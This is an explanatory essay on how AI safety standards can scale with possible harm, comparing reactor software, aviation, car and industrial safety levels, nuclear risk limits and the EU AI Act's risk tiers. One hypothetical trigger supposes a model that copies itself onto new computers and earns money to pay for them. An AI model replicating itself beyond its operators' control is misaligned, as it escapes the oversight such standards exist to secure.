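# Proportionate safety standards for AI, and what happens when a standard does not say how safe is safe enough

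## What a safety standard has to specify

An AI safety standard is a requirement that a legislature, a standards body or a firm sets for AI systems. It states when it applies and what the maker or operator of a system must then do or show. Many governments now hold that these requirements should be stricter when the possible harm is greater, a principle called proportionality. Under this principle, software that controls a nuclear reactor would face stricter requirements than software that recommends music. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes versions of the principle in the European Union, China and the United States.

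When a reactor gets out of control the cost can be enormous. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed 30 people, estimates of the later deaths run from about 4,000 to 16,000, and one estimate of the economic cost comes to $700 billion. (A flawed reactor design and operator error caused the accident, not software. But control software has the job of keeping a reactor away from the conditions in which such things happen.)

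*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, reports on a 2023 workshop whose participants thought the number of people a system reaches matters as much as the harm to each of them. Their main example was social media. A feed that leaves one user unhappy with their body does a fairly small harm, but a system that does this to millions of people a day may do a very large one. A music recommender is a milder case, because the harm from a failure is perhaps only slightly more than hearing a disliked song and skipping it, but that harm is also multiplied by the number of listeners.

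People have made comparisons like this for some years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a festival audience in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Fortune, 2023). The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, used sandwiches as an example of something harmless: "We would not want nuclear reactors tested in the same category as sandwiches."

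The reactor example is still partly hypothetical. Existing plants run on conventional control loops that engineers tune by hand for each plant, a design that *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces to the 1970s. That may change under *Proposed Part 57*, a licensing rule for very small reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in May 2026. Power Magazine reports that the rule could allow remote and autonomous operation, possibly with one licensed operator overseeing a whole fleet. The rule is also an example of proportionality, since the NRC aims to keep safety and security requirements "commensurate with the potential hazards" of each facility.

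### Triggers, obligations and risk

Every safety standard has a triggering condition, which determines the systems it covers, and an obligation, which specifies the work required. Under a standard for AI companies, for example, if a model can copy itself onto new computers and earn the money to pay for them, its developer might have to spend 5% of the training cost on security audits before releasing it.

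Reactor software already has standards of this form. Engineers sort the functions of a plant's control systems into safety categories, with category A for the most important. Software for category A functions must meet one international standard, IEC 60880, and software for categories B and C must meet another, IEC 62138, according to the Slovenian standards institute's summary (SIST, 2019). The category is what triggers the requirements, and a music recommender may well meet no trigger and so have no requirements to satisfy.

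A good trigger tracks risk, which has a settled meaning in safety work. Electropedia (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. OPSS, the British government's product safety office, describes a severity scale with four categories, ranging from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting illness or death. Probability needs a unit of exposure, such as a year of operation or an hour of flight, because a regulator can learn very little from "one in a million" without one.

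Safety engineers often multiply the probability of an accident by its severity. Suppose one plant has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance per year of an accident that kills one. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. A standard based only on this number treats the two plants alike, which is a moral choice more than a technical one.

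A system's risk also depends on when one measures it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inherent risk, the risk before any safety measures, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. A reactor's inherent risk is very high, but its containment building, shutdown system and well-tested software lower the residual risk. For the music recommender, the two are close because the inherent risk is already so low. It makes sense to base a trigger on inherent risk and to apply the limit on acceptable risk to residual risk. If the trigger were based on residual risk, a firm could cite its own safety measures as a reason not to check them.

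### Four things to fix

A safety standard has to specify which harms count, how much risk of those harms it allows, what evidence shows compliance, and who judges that evidence. Otherwise, even a detailed obligation can leave unclear what would satisfy it.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence account of how an American nuclear plant wins approval specifies all four: the harm is a meltdown, the permitted risk is below one in a million per year, the evidence is a study the company supplies, and the judges are government-appointed experts who must approve that study. An equivalent sentence for a music recommender is hard to write. The institute cites no source for the one-in-a-million figure, so the example is better evidence of the form such a requirement takes than of the actual American limit.

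A safety standard has to specify which harms it covers. For a reactor, the list is short and few people would dispute it: damage to the core, a release of radioactive material, and radiation doses to workers and neighbours. For the recommender, somebody has to decide whether to count wasted hours, explicit lyrics on a child's account, or the lost income of musicians it ranks low. The choice of framework can settle this without anybody noticing. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by harm to people. A music company that followed only ISO 31000 could spend its whole effort on the risk that subscribers cancel and still be managing risk as that standard defines it.

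The permitted level is the hardest of the four to agree on. Einarsson and colleagues list several things people might mean when they call an AI system safe: that it harms nobody, that it does more good than harm, that it does less harm than whatever it replaces, or that it might do less harm than its predecessor at some future date. New reactor software that fails slightly less often than the old software meets the third definition but not the first. No single level suits every use, either. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that the rate of missed cases people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease. It proposes that general AI standards supply the methods and that standards for each sector adapt them to particular uses.

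Levy and Perl argue that AI regulation does not specify how safe is safe enough. They examined the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and found that none of them defines "acceptable risk" in numbers. Other industries do have numerical limits, including British nuclear power and American aviation. The more harm a system can do, the more the lack of a limit matters. It matters little for the recommender, where even one bad suggestion in five would not need a regulator's attention.

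A standard also has to specify what evidence is needed to show that a system meets its requirements. Engineers call this evidence assurance when it comes with an argument that connects it to the requirement. A music service can probably rely on its own logs and a count of complaints, but reactor software cannot. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models wherever AI has a safety-related role. Under the paper's interpretation, a learned approximation does not meet this expectation if it replaces the validated physics or is the only check on its own output.

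Levy and Perl propose a method that separates setting the required level of safety from testing whether a model meets it. First, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which it must hold. They treat this as a value judgment that belongs to the authority. Then a tester makes many small random changes to an input, records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time, and uses those scores to estimate how often the model would answer wrongly. The tester needs access only to the model's outputs. On small aviation networks, where an exact count is possible, the estimates came within 1% of the true probabilities.

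This result is useful but would not settle the reactor case. If the 1% is the difference between two probabilities rather than a relative error, it is ten thousand times larger than a one-in-a-million limit. The method also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, and Levy and Perl concede that this assumption fails for some kinds of input. It covers only random faults, so relying on it as evidence leaves deliberate attacks out of the list of harms.

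Finally, a standard has to specify who judges whether a system meets it. Nuclear regulators took a while to agree on how to judge software. The International Atomic Energy Agency's first safety guide devoted to software and European regulators' first common position on licensing it both appeared in September 2000, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hard guidelines made for computer software*. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, publishes a document on reactor software that has one chapter on independent assessment and another on requirements graded by importance to safety. Music recommenders usually get no independent assessment, and it would be odd to insist on one.

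The four are not independent. A judge who has no permitted level to apply must supply one. If the standard names no outside judge either, the firm supplies both, which makes the level a self-set minimum. A standard can leave the level open for honest reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues that specific requirements need revision as fast as the technology changes, while abstract ones that appeal to the "state-of-the-art" last longer but give auditors little to check against.

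A safety standard can be detailed without saying how safe is safe enough. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores countries on how specific their safety standards are, with top marks for detailed technical requirements. Specificity is sensible to measure, but a country could earn a high score with pages of test procedures and never state how many failures are too many.

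### What a claim of safety amounts to

David Manheim, a researcher on risk and policy, argued in 2023 that calling a system safe means nothing unless somebody has stated what would count as unsafe. His example was a metal rod, which a manufacturer rates for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures. An engineer can test the rod under those conditions, and it fails if it bends too far. The same rod might pass for use at one temperature and fail at another. Engineers call this verification, and it is possible only when there is a requirement the rod could fail to meet.

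Manheim argued that language models come with no such requirement. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can test for known failures, but nobody has decided beforehand which results would disqualify the model or where people must not use it. He concluded that red-teaming without a standard is meaningless, and that a model released without one is unsafe.

Readers objected almost immediately. One critic imagined two identical rods, with a standard for the first but not the second, and argued that the cars containing them would be equally safe. The critic agreed that building a car with the second rod would be foolish, but only because of what the builder doesn't know about it.

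Others pointed out that people recognise many dangers, such as grizzly bears, without a safety standard. Nearly everyone would call a machine that killed 99% of life on earth unsafe, even without a formal definition of the term. Tests can also be informative without a pass mark. When skilled testers tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of GPT-4 and failed, that was some evidence that the behaviour is hard to produce. One reader added that if "safe" only meant "meets the standard", nobody could complain that a standard lets dangerous things through.

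These objections defeat the strong version of the argument. Manheim conceded that a thing can be safe or unsafe whether or not anybody knows it, and that "it might kill nearly everyone" is a concrete, if informal, idea of failure. But he maintained that nobody is entitled to call a system safe in some respect unless somebody can describe how it might be unsafe in that respect. He was criticizing companies that call a product safe without describing what an unsafe one would be like.

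The narrower version seems right. It applies mainly to the harms, the first of the four things, and doesn't show that every standard needs a number. People can check a claim that reactor software is safe because the harm and the limit are on record. A claim that a recommender is safe may well be true, but to check it, they would first have to ask what the company meant.

### Two senses of "standard"

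One of Manheim's critics noticed the further difficulty that a rod meeting its standard is safe only if the standard is reasonable, and nobody had defined "reasonable". The word comes from a different tradition, in which "standard" means almost the opposite of what it means in engineering.

Engineers use "standard" to mean a technical requirement that people can read before they act, such as the load a rod must hold at a given temperature. Lawyers use it to mean an open-ended norm, such as a duty to take reasonable care, and a court or regulator decides after the event what the norm required. Lawyers call a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. A driver under that duty may learn only at trial what speed was reasonable.

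Binding regulations and technical standards often work together. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives them distinct roles, with the regulations laying down the essential requirements. A law can therefore use broad words without harm as long as a technical standard under it fixes the level of safety. Problems arise when the technical standard uses broad words too. Ziosi and colleagues describe a common principle in safety work, that operators should reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". On its own, this principle requires a reactor operator to reduce risk but doesn't specify the level at which to stop, which is one reason the British nuclear regulator also sets numerical limits.

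A safety standard is vague if it relies on words like "reasonable" or "acceptable" without stating what level of safety would meet them. A vague standard is tolerable for a music recommender, because a court can decide what was reasonable after someone complains, but for a reactor that decision would come only after an accident.

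## How required safety can rise with the possible harm

Older industries mostly set the required level of safety before an accident happens. Before anyone builds the control system for a chemical plant, an airliner or a car, engineers work out what would happen if it failed. The worse the possible harm, the less often the system may fail and the more work its makers must do to show that it is good enough.

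The most general of these schemes is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It was first published in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. Standards for cars, railways, machinery and nuclear plants build on it. Lundteigen (2026) explains how the standard works in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

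### From a hazard to a level

Engineers start with the plant's inherent risk to work out which safety systems it needs. They list what could go wrong, how often it might happen and what the consequences would be, usually in a workshop with people who design, run and maintain the equipment. Then they compare each risk with the acceptable level. If a risk is too high, safety functions have to reduce it to that level.

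Suppose the pressure in a vessel would become dangerous once every ten years, and the acceptable frequency for a burst is once in 50,000 years. An automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. IEC 61508 groups such figures into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL 1 function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each level above that is ten times stricter, which puts this shutdown in SIL 3. Functions that work continuously have an hourly limit instead, which at SIL 4 is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

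A programmer could not learn much from the number alone about how to write the software. The calculation also deals mainly with parts that break at random, so it misses failures built in from the start, such as those caused by a mistake in the specification. The level therefore also determines how much care the work needs. For example, rules for managing the project are mandatory at every level, but their required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Formal methods, in which engineers write the specification as mathematics, carry no recommendation at SIL 1 but are recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Systematic checks for error-prone code become "highly recommended" at SIL 3, which means a developer who skips them has to explain why.

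Higher levels also require more redundancy. If between 60% and 90% of the failures of a complex device, such as a programmable controller, are either safe or detected in time, one device is enough for SIL 1. With such devices, SIL 2 requires an arrangement that still works after one dangerous fault, and SIL 3 requires one that still works after two. These rules apply even when the calculated probability of failure is already low enough. Lundteigen explains them as a limit on the industry's reliance on its own calculations, since a designer who assumes optimistic failure rates can make too simple a system look adequate.

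An independent reviewer, often from a separate company, then checks the work. Process plants must have this review before they start up and again at intervals, for example every five years. Operators must also record actual failures and redo the calculation with them. If a function fails more often than its level allows, they can test it more frequently, but they may eventually have to replace the equipment.

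IEC 61508 does not specify what risk is acceptable. Lundteigen writes that authorities, companies or society may decide this, depending on the industry. The standard is therefore exact about what SIL 3 involves but much less exact about which hazards require it. A chemical company that picks its own acceptable frequency for a burst sets its own minimum level of safety, even though a very rigorous procedure follows from that choice.

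### Aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers classify a failure by its effect on the flight, as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect. These classes correspond to levels A to E in DO-178C, the standard for software aboard aircraft. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists fly-by-wire controls and autopilots among the systems at levels A and B. The associated failure rates range from about one in a billion hours at level A to one in a thousand at level D, with no real limit at level E. According to DO-178C, however, engineers cannot quantify the chance of a software error as they can for random hardware failures. For software, a stricter level therefore mostly requires more thorough development and checking.

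Carmakers use ISO 26262, which scores a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault matters, runs from 1 to 4. Controllability runs from 1 (a driver can easily cope) to 3 (hardly anyone could). The standard gives the results in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives no level. Of the 36 combinations, half get no level and only one gets D.

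An airbag that goes off by itself is a level D hazard, a brake light failure is level B, and the loss of both rear lights is level A. The level depends partly on how well a driver could control the car after the fault, so the same fault can get a stricter level in a car that drives itself, where no driver is ready to take over. A carmaker can meet level D with two parts that each meet only level B, provided they are properly independent.

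The three schemes line up roughly like this, going by Lohn's figures:

| Approximate limit on failures per hour | IEC 61508 | Aircraft software | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | – | A | – |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | – | D |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | B | B and C |
| 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 | – | A |
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | C | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | – | D | – |

Lohn admits that treating the levels only as failure rates is unfair to the standards. The table is a rough guide to scale and is of little use for judging whether a level B aircraft program is better than a level C car program.

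If the hazard analysis puts a system in too mild a class, all the requirements that follow from it are too weak. This happened with the flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

A music recommender is excluded at this first step because the carmakers' severity scale starts at light injuries, and a bad recommendation causes none. In aviation terms, the recommender would be level E. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 excludes any single system that needs less than SIL 1, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a comment page from the British standards body BSI.

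### AI at the higher levels

Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read it slightly less strictly, saying that it does "not recommend" AI at SIL 2 or above. Under the standard, a developer may still use a technique that is not recommended but should justify doing so. The difference may not matter much in practice, since Sovrano and Masetti also conclude that the standard effectively forbids AI in many critical infrastructures.

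The objection is that learned software is very hard to check. A reviewer can compare the code of an ordinary shutdown program with its written specification. A trained neural network's specification is only implicit in its training data, and a reviewer cannot check the network in the same way. The network may also behave unexpectedly in situations the data did not cover. A developer would therefore struggle to show that the software is correct, understandable and predictable, as the standard requires at the higher levels.

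Sovrano and Masetti report similar bans at high levels in DO-178C and in IEC 60880, the standard for the most important nuclear software. They knew of only one safety standard that allowed AI, ISO 26262, and it did so by not mentioning AI.

An hourly failure limit can also require very high accuracy in each decision. Lohn considers a vision system that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. To stay within one failure in a thousand hours, the loosest rate in aviation, it could misread only about one image in 36 million. At level A, it could misread only one in 36 trillion. This assumes that every misread image counts as a failure, which a sensible designer would avoid by adding independent sensors or letting simpler software overrule the network. Lohn's accuracy figures for real systems date from 2020 and no longer reflect what AI can do, but the same calculation still applies to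 any system that makes many decisions an hour.

Newer guidance is more permissive. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that offers only advice, but a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, the successor's planned scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. According to ISO/IEC's project record, the part containing examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

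For a reactor, the conventional guard is probably the easiest of these to defend. A learned controller could adjust the plant for efficiency, while a simple, separately certified circuit shut it down whenever the pressure passed a fixed limit. The controller could then be wrong fairly often without causing an accident, as long as the circuit worked and did not depend on the controller. Putting the AI inside the shutdown function would be harder to defend, because there would be no backup if it failed.

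The third edition of IEC 61508 will also treat AI differently. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft that national committees voted on, sorts AI software into classes according to how well engineers can check it with established safety methods. The draft applies to class I as it stands, and to class II together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. For class III, the scope of the general part mentions only the hardware that runs the software. The draft also adds requirements for reviewers' independence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

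Individual industries are also developing their own AI standards. Carmakers have had a specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), since December 2024. For railways, a draft amendment to the software standard sets out limits and approved uses for AI. iTeh's *Railway Applications* lists modest uses, such as drafting documents and ranking test cases.

A developer who is permitted to use AI may still have no agreed way to show that it is safe. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI. It advises developers to find other arguments where they cannot follow conventional practice. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) likewise calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning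 components in safety-critical systems.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some authorities go beyond setting levels and publish how much risk they will tolerate. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). At exactly that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have an average of one such failure a century.

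British nuclear regulation sets two thresholds for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable".

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limits for a nuclear plant as less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the core and less than 1 in 1,000,000 for a large release of radioactive material. The Future of Life Institute gives the limit for a meltdown as one in a million, which is a hundred times stricter than the core-damage limit. It appears to have mistaken the limit for a large release for the limit for a meltdown. A country with 100 reactors, all exactly at the American core-damage limit, would expect one damaged core a century. France's core-damage limit is ten times lower than the American one.

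Sources differ on how directly these figures bind anyone. Behrens and Özcan say American operators must show that they meet the figures. Koessler and colleagues say instead that the NRC consults its safety goals when it decides whether plants in general need a new requirement. In that case, a plant's owner would mostly deal with the requirement rather than the figure behind it.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

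A plant whose risk is above the higher of the two British figures may not run, however expensive it would be to make it safer. If the risk is below the lower figure, the operator need not do anything more. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The framework goes back to a British law of 1974, and shipping, aerospace and other industries have since adopted it.

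Suppose a reactor exposes a neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, and an extra cooling pump would halve that risk. The operator must install the pump even if it costs somewhat more than the added safety is worth, because it can leave the pump out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Operators justify such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough. The regulator judges each safety case individually, so two plants can end up with different measures.

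The phrase is vague, and critics also say that it encourages too much caution and holds back innovation. But the two limits restrict how much the vagueness can matter. However well an operator argues about what is practicable, the permitted risk can rise by at most a factor of 100, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000.

### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on one person's risk does not distinguish between a hundred accidents that each kill one person and one accident that kills a hundred. Regulators who care about the difference set a separate limit for each size of accident. One simple way to do this is with the formula

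F × Nᵃ = C

where F is the tolerated frequency per year, N is the number of deaths, C is a constant and a is an exponent that somebody has to choose. Suppose an accident with one death is tolerable once in 1,000 years. Then C is 0.001, and the other limits follow:

| Deaths in the accident | Tolerated per year if a = 1 | Tolerated per year if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
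| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

When a is 1, every row has the same expected number of deaths, 0.001 a year, which reflects the view that only expected deaths matter. When a is 2, the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is a thousand times stricter than when a is 1.

The choice would treat the two earlier plants differently, even though they have the same expected number of deaths. With a equal to 2, a regulator who would barely tolerate a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of killing one person would tolerate an accident that killed 10,000 people at most once in 10 billion years. The plant with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such an accident would exceed that limit by a factor of 10,000.

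The right exponent isn't obvious. A disaster that kills 1,000 people at once can empty a town and overwhelm its hospitals, which the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents would not do. This supports an exponent above 1. But an exponent of 2, taken literally, implies that preventing one accident with 1,000 deaths is worth 1,000 times as much as preventing 1,000 accidents with one death each, even though both save the same number of people. That seems hard to defend to the families of people who die in small accidents. An exponent somewhat above 1 may be the most reasonable, though the mathematics does not require it.

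For the music recommender the formula has nothing to work on, because N is zero.

### Showing that a system meets its limit

A very low limit creates a problem of evidence. Suppose a reactor's control system has to cause fewer than one accident in a million years, and its maker wants to show this simply by running it and waiting. If the true rate is r accidents a year and accidents happen independently, the chance of seeing none in T years of operation is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that r is below one in a million, the maker needs this chance to be at most 5% when r is exactly one in a million. So

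T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million system-years.

A thousand identical reactors would have to run for 3,000 years without an accident. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million system-years. The calculation assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same, so a major update would restart the count. For the aviation limit, the same method requires 3 billion flight-hours, or about 340,000 years in the air.

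By contrast, the music recommender can be tested in about an hour. If one bad suggestion in five is tolerable, 14 good songs in a row are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its suggestions are bad less often than that. If it does badly, the only harm is that the tester hears some songs they dislike.

Nuclear engineers get around the problem by splitting the accident into steps. If a dangerous rise in pressure happens once in 1,000 years, and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident happens once in a million years. A test rig can put the shutdown through 3,000 simulated demands fairly quickly, and 3,000 successes in a row would support the failure rate of one in 1,000 demands.

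Multiplying the steps' failure probabilities is valid only if the steps fail independently. A second copy of the same program adds very little protection against a programming mistake, because both copies will fail on the same input. An earthquake might both cause the rise in pressure and break the shutdown system. It is also hard to make simulated demands on the system resemble real ones. For these reasons, the standards require reviews, restricted programming methods and separate channels at the higher levels. Engineers cannot measure very low failure rates directly, so they rely partly on evidence about how people built the system.

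Other industries accept more learning from experience. Lohn notes that companies first released autonomous vehicles in small numbers and confined areas, which works because one crash does limited harm. Nuclear regulators want the safety analysis finished before a plant starts operating, because its first serious failure could be the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

### Where the figures came from

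In a 1969 paper in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure acceptable risk. He estimated the risk of death per hour in various activities, assuming that people's behaviour shows what they are willing to accept. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in ones imposed on them, such as the supply of electric power. By this reasoning, the limit on risk should be much stricter for a reactor's neighbours, who probably had no say in where it was built, than for skiers.

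The method's weakness is that people may live with a risk because they have never heard of it or cannot afford to avoid it. Someone who drives an old car to work hasn't necessarily decided that its brakes are good enough. Still, regulators have used versions of the method. Koessler and colleagues report that some looked at everyday activities such as driving, and that the NRC compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity.

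Regulators often seem to have copied their risk limits from each other, which would explain why so many of them limit an individual's chance of death to 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Copying makes the risks from different industries consistent, and it saves each regulator from having to defend a price on human life. But if the first regulator chose badly, the others repeat the mistake, and an industry with larger benefits may deserve a looser limit than the one its regulator copied.

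A few have tried to work out the costs and benefits systematically. In shipping, regulators calculated how much benefit to society should accompany each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used the airlines' revenue as a measure of benefit. So even here, one industry's answer came from another. Revenue is also a rough measure, since it leaves out any benefit that nobody pays for. (Whether numerical limits could work for frontier AI, where both risks and benefits are much harder to estimate, is a further question.)

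Limits diverge for large accidents. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. The loosest limit is a British one for transporting dangerous substances, and the strictest is a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels. The two countries' thresholds for an unacceptable frequency, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion a year, also differ by a factor of 100,000.

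The exponent could account for much of this. If two countries tolerate the same frequency for a single death but one uses an exponent of 1 and the other an exponent of 2, their limits for 1,000 deaths will differ by a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of 100 could come from a stricter starting point for a single death or from what each limit covers. A limit for one tunnel has to be lower than a limit for a transport system, because a country has many tunnels and their risks add up.

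American rocket launch rules show why it matters which hazards a limit covers. Regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the new limit is more than three times each of the old ones.

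## Assigning an AI system to a risk level

A hazard analysis examines a single system, such as a plant, an aircraft or a car. A general law on AI needs a quicker method because it may cover chatbots, exam graders and traffic lights, which are too many systems to analyze individually before deciding which ones need attention. Lawmakers and AI companies therefore sort systems into risk levels, often called tiers, by what people use them for, what they can do, or how much computation went into training them.

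### Sorting by use

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes four tiers. The Act bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses are legal, but the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) has to manage the risks, document the design and allow for human oversight. The duties for limited-risk systems are mostly to inform people, so a chatbot has to disclose that it is a machine unless this is obvious. Everything else is minimal risk, for which the Act sets no duties. Teichmann puts entertainment in this tier, so the music recommender belongs there.

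Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I of the Act, which lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body. The second is through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex III classifies systems by their use, not by how well they work, so it covers software that selects job applicants but not software that selects songs.

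An AI system that shuts down a nuclear reactor would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude those in nuclear energy production, because separate treaties and EU laws deal with nuclear power. Only the electrical side of a nuclear plant could come under Annex III. Annex I does not list reactors either. A national nuclear regulator would still demand far more of the system than the Act does. The tier shows how much the Act requires, which can be very different from how much harm the system could do.

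What decides the tier is the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider does the classifying, and national market surveillance authorities supervise. This has a real advantage. An inspector can read a brochure before anything has gone wrong, whereas a failure rate may take years to measure. But an intended purpose contains neither the probability of a harm nor the number of people it would reach. It also leaves out uses that the provider did not intend and uses that nobody has put on the list yet. (The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it.)

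### The exemption for listed systems

A provider whose system is on the Annex III list may still conclude that it is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case;
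- prepares for an assessment that comes later.

In university admissions, software that sorts applications into undergraduate and graduate piles or flags duplicates can be exempt from the high-risk level, but software that scores applicants cannot. Software that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" cannot be exempt either, because the European Commission regards that as a value judgment that may affect the outcome. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance, is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

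The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Under the draft guidelines, there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether the system is actually risky. Meeting one condition is enough, even if some risks remain. The provider must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. An authority can demand the document, overrule the provider, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

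The Commission has tried to keep the exemption narrow. Its draft guidelines treat modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system, so a company cannot split a hiring tool into small modules and exempt each one. Adding a human who approves the output does not earn the exemption either. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned businesses in June 2026 that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate. The guidelines are still a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form.

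The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept the four conditions but reduced what a provider has to register. Providers previously had to submit "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption, according to the old text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm. The current text, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, drops this requirement, though the database entry still names the condition the provider relied on. A rejected job applicant could therefore find out that the maker of a hiring tool considers it "preparatory", but not why. The full reasoning stays in the company's files, and an authority has little reason to ask for it unless it already suspects something.

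### Other changes in 2026

The amendment also redefined "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Without that exception, a carmaker could describe a system that adjusts the brakes as a comfort feature. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with some allowance for general image tools that have adequate safeguards.

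The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Parliament and the Council postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for Annex I systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, so providers have some reason to launch early.

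### Sorting by capability

A use-based list works poorly for a model that can do thousands of things. Some developers and campaigners therefore look at what a model can do, whatever its maker says it is for. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safety measures once a model has it.

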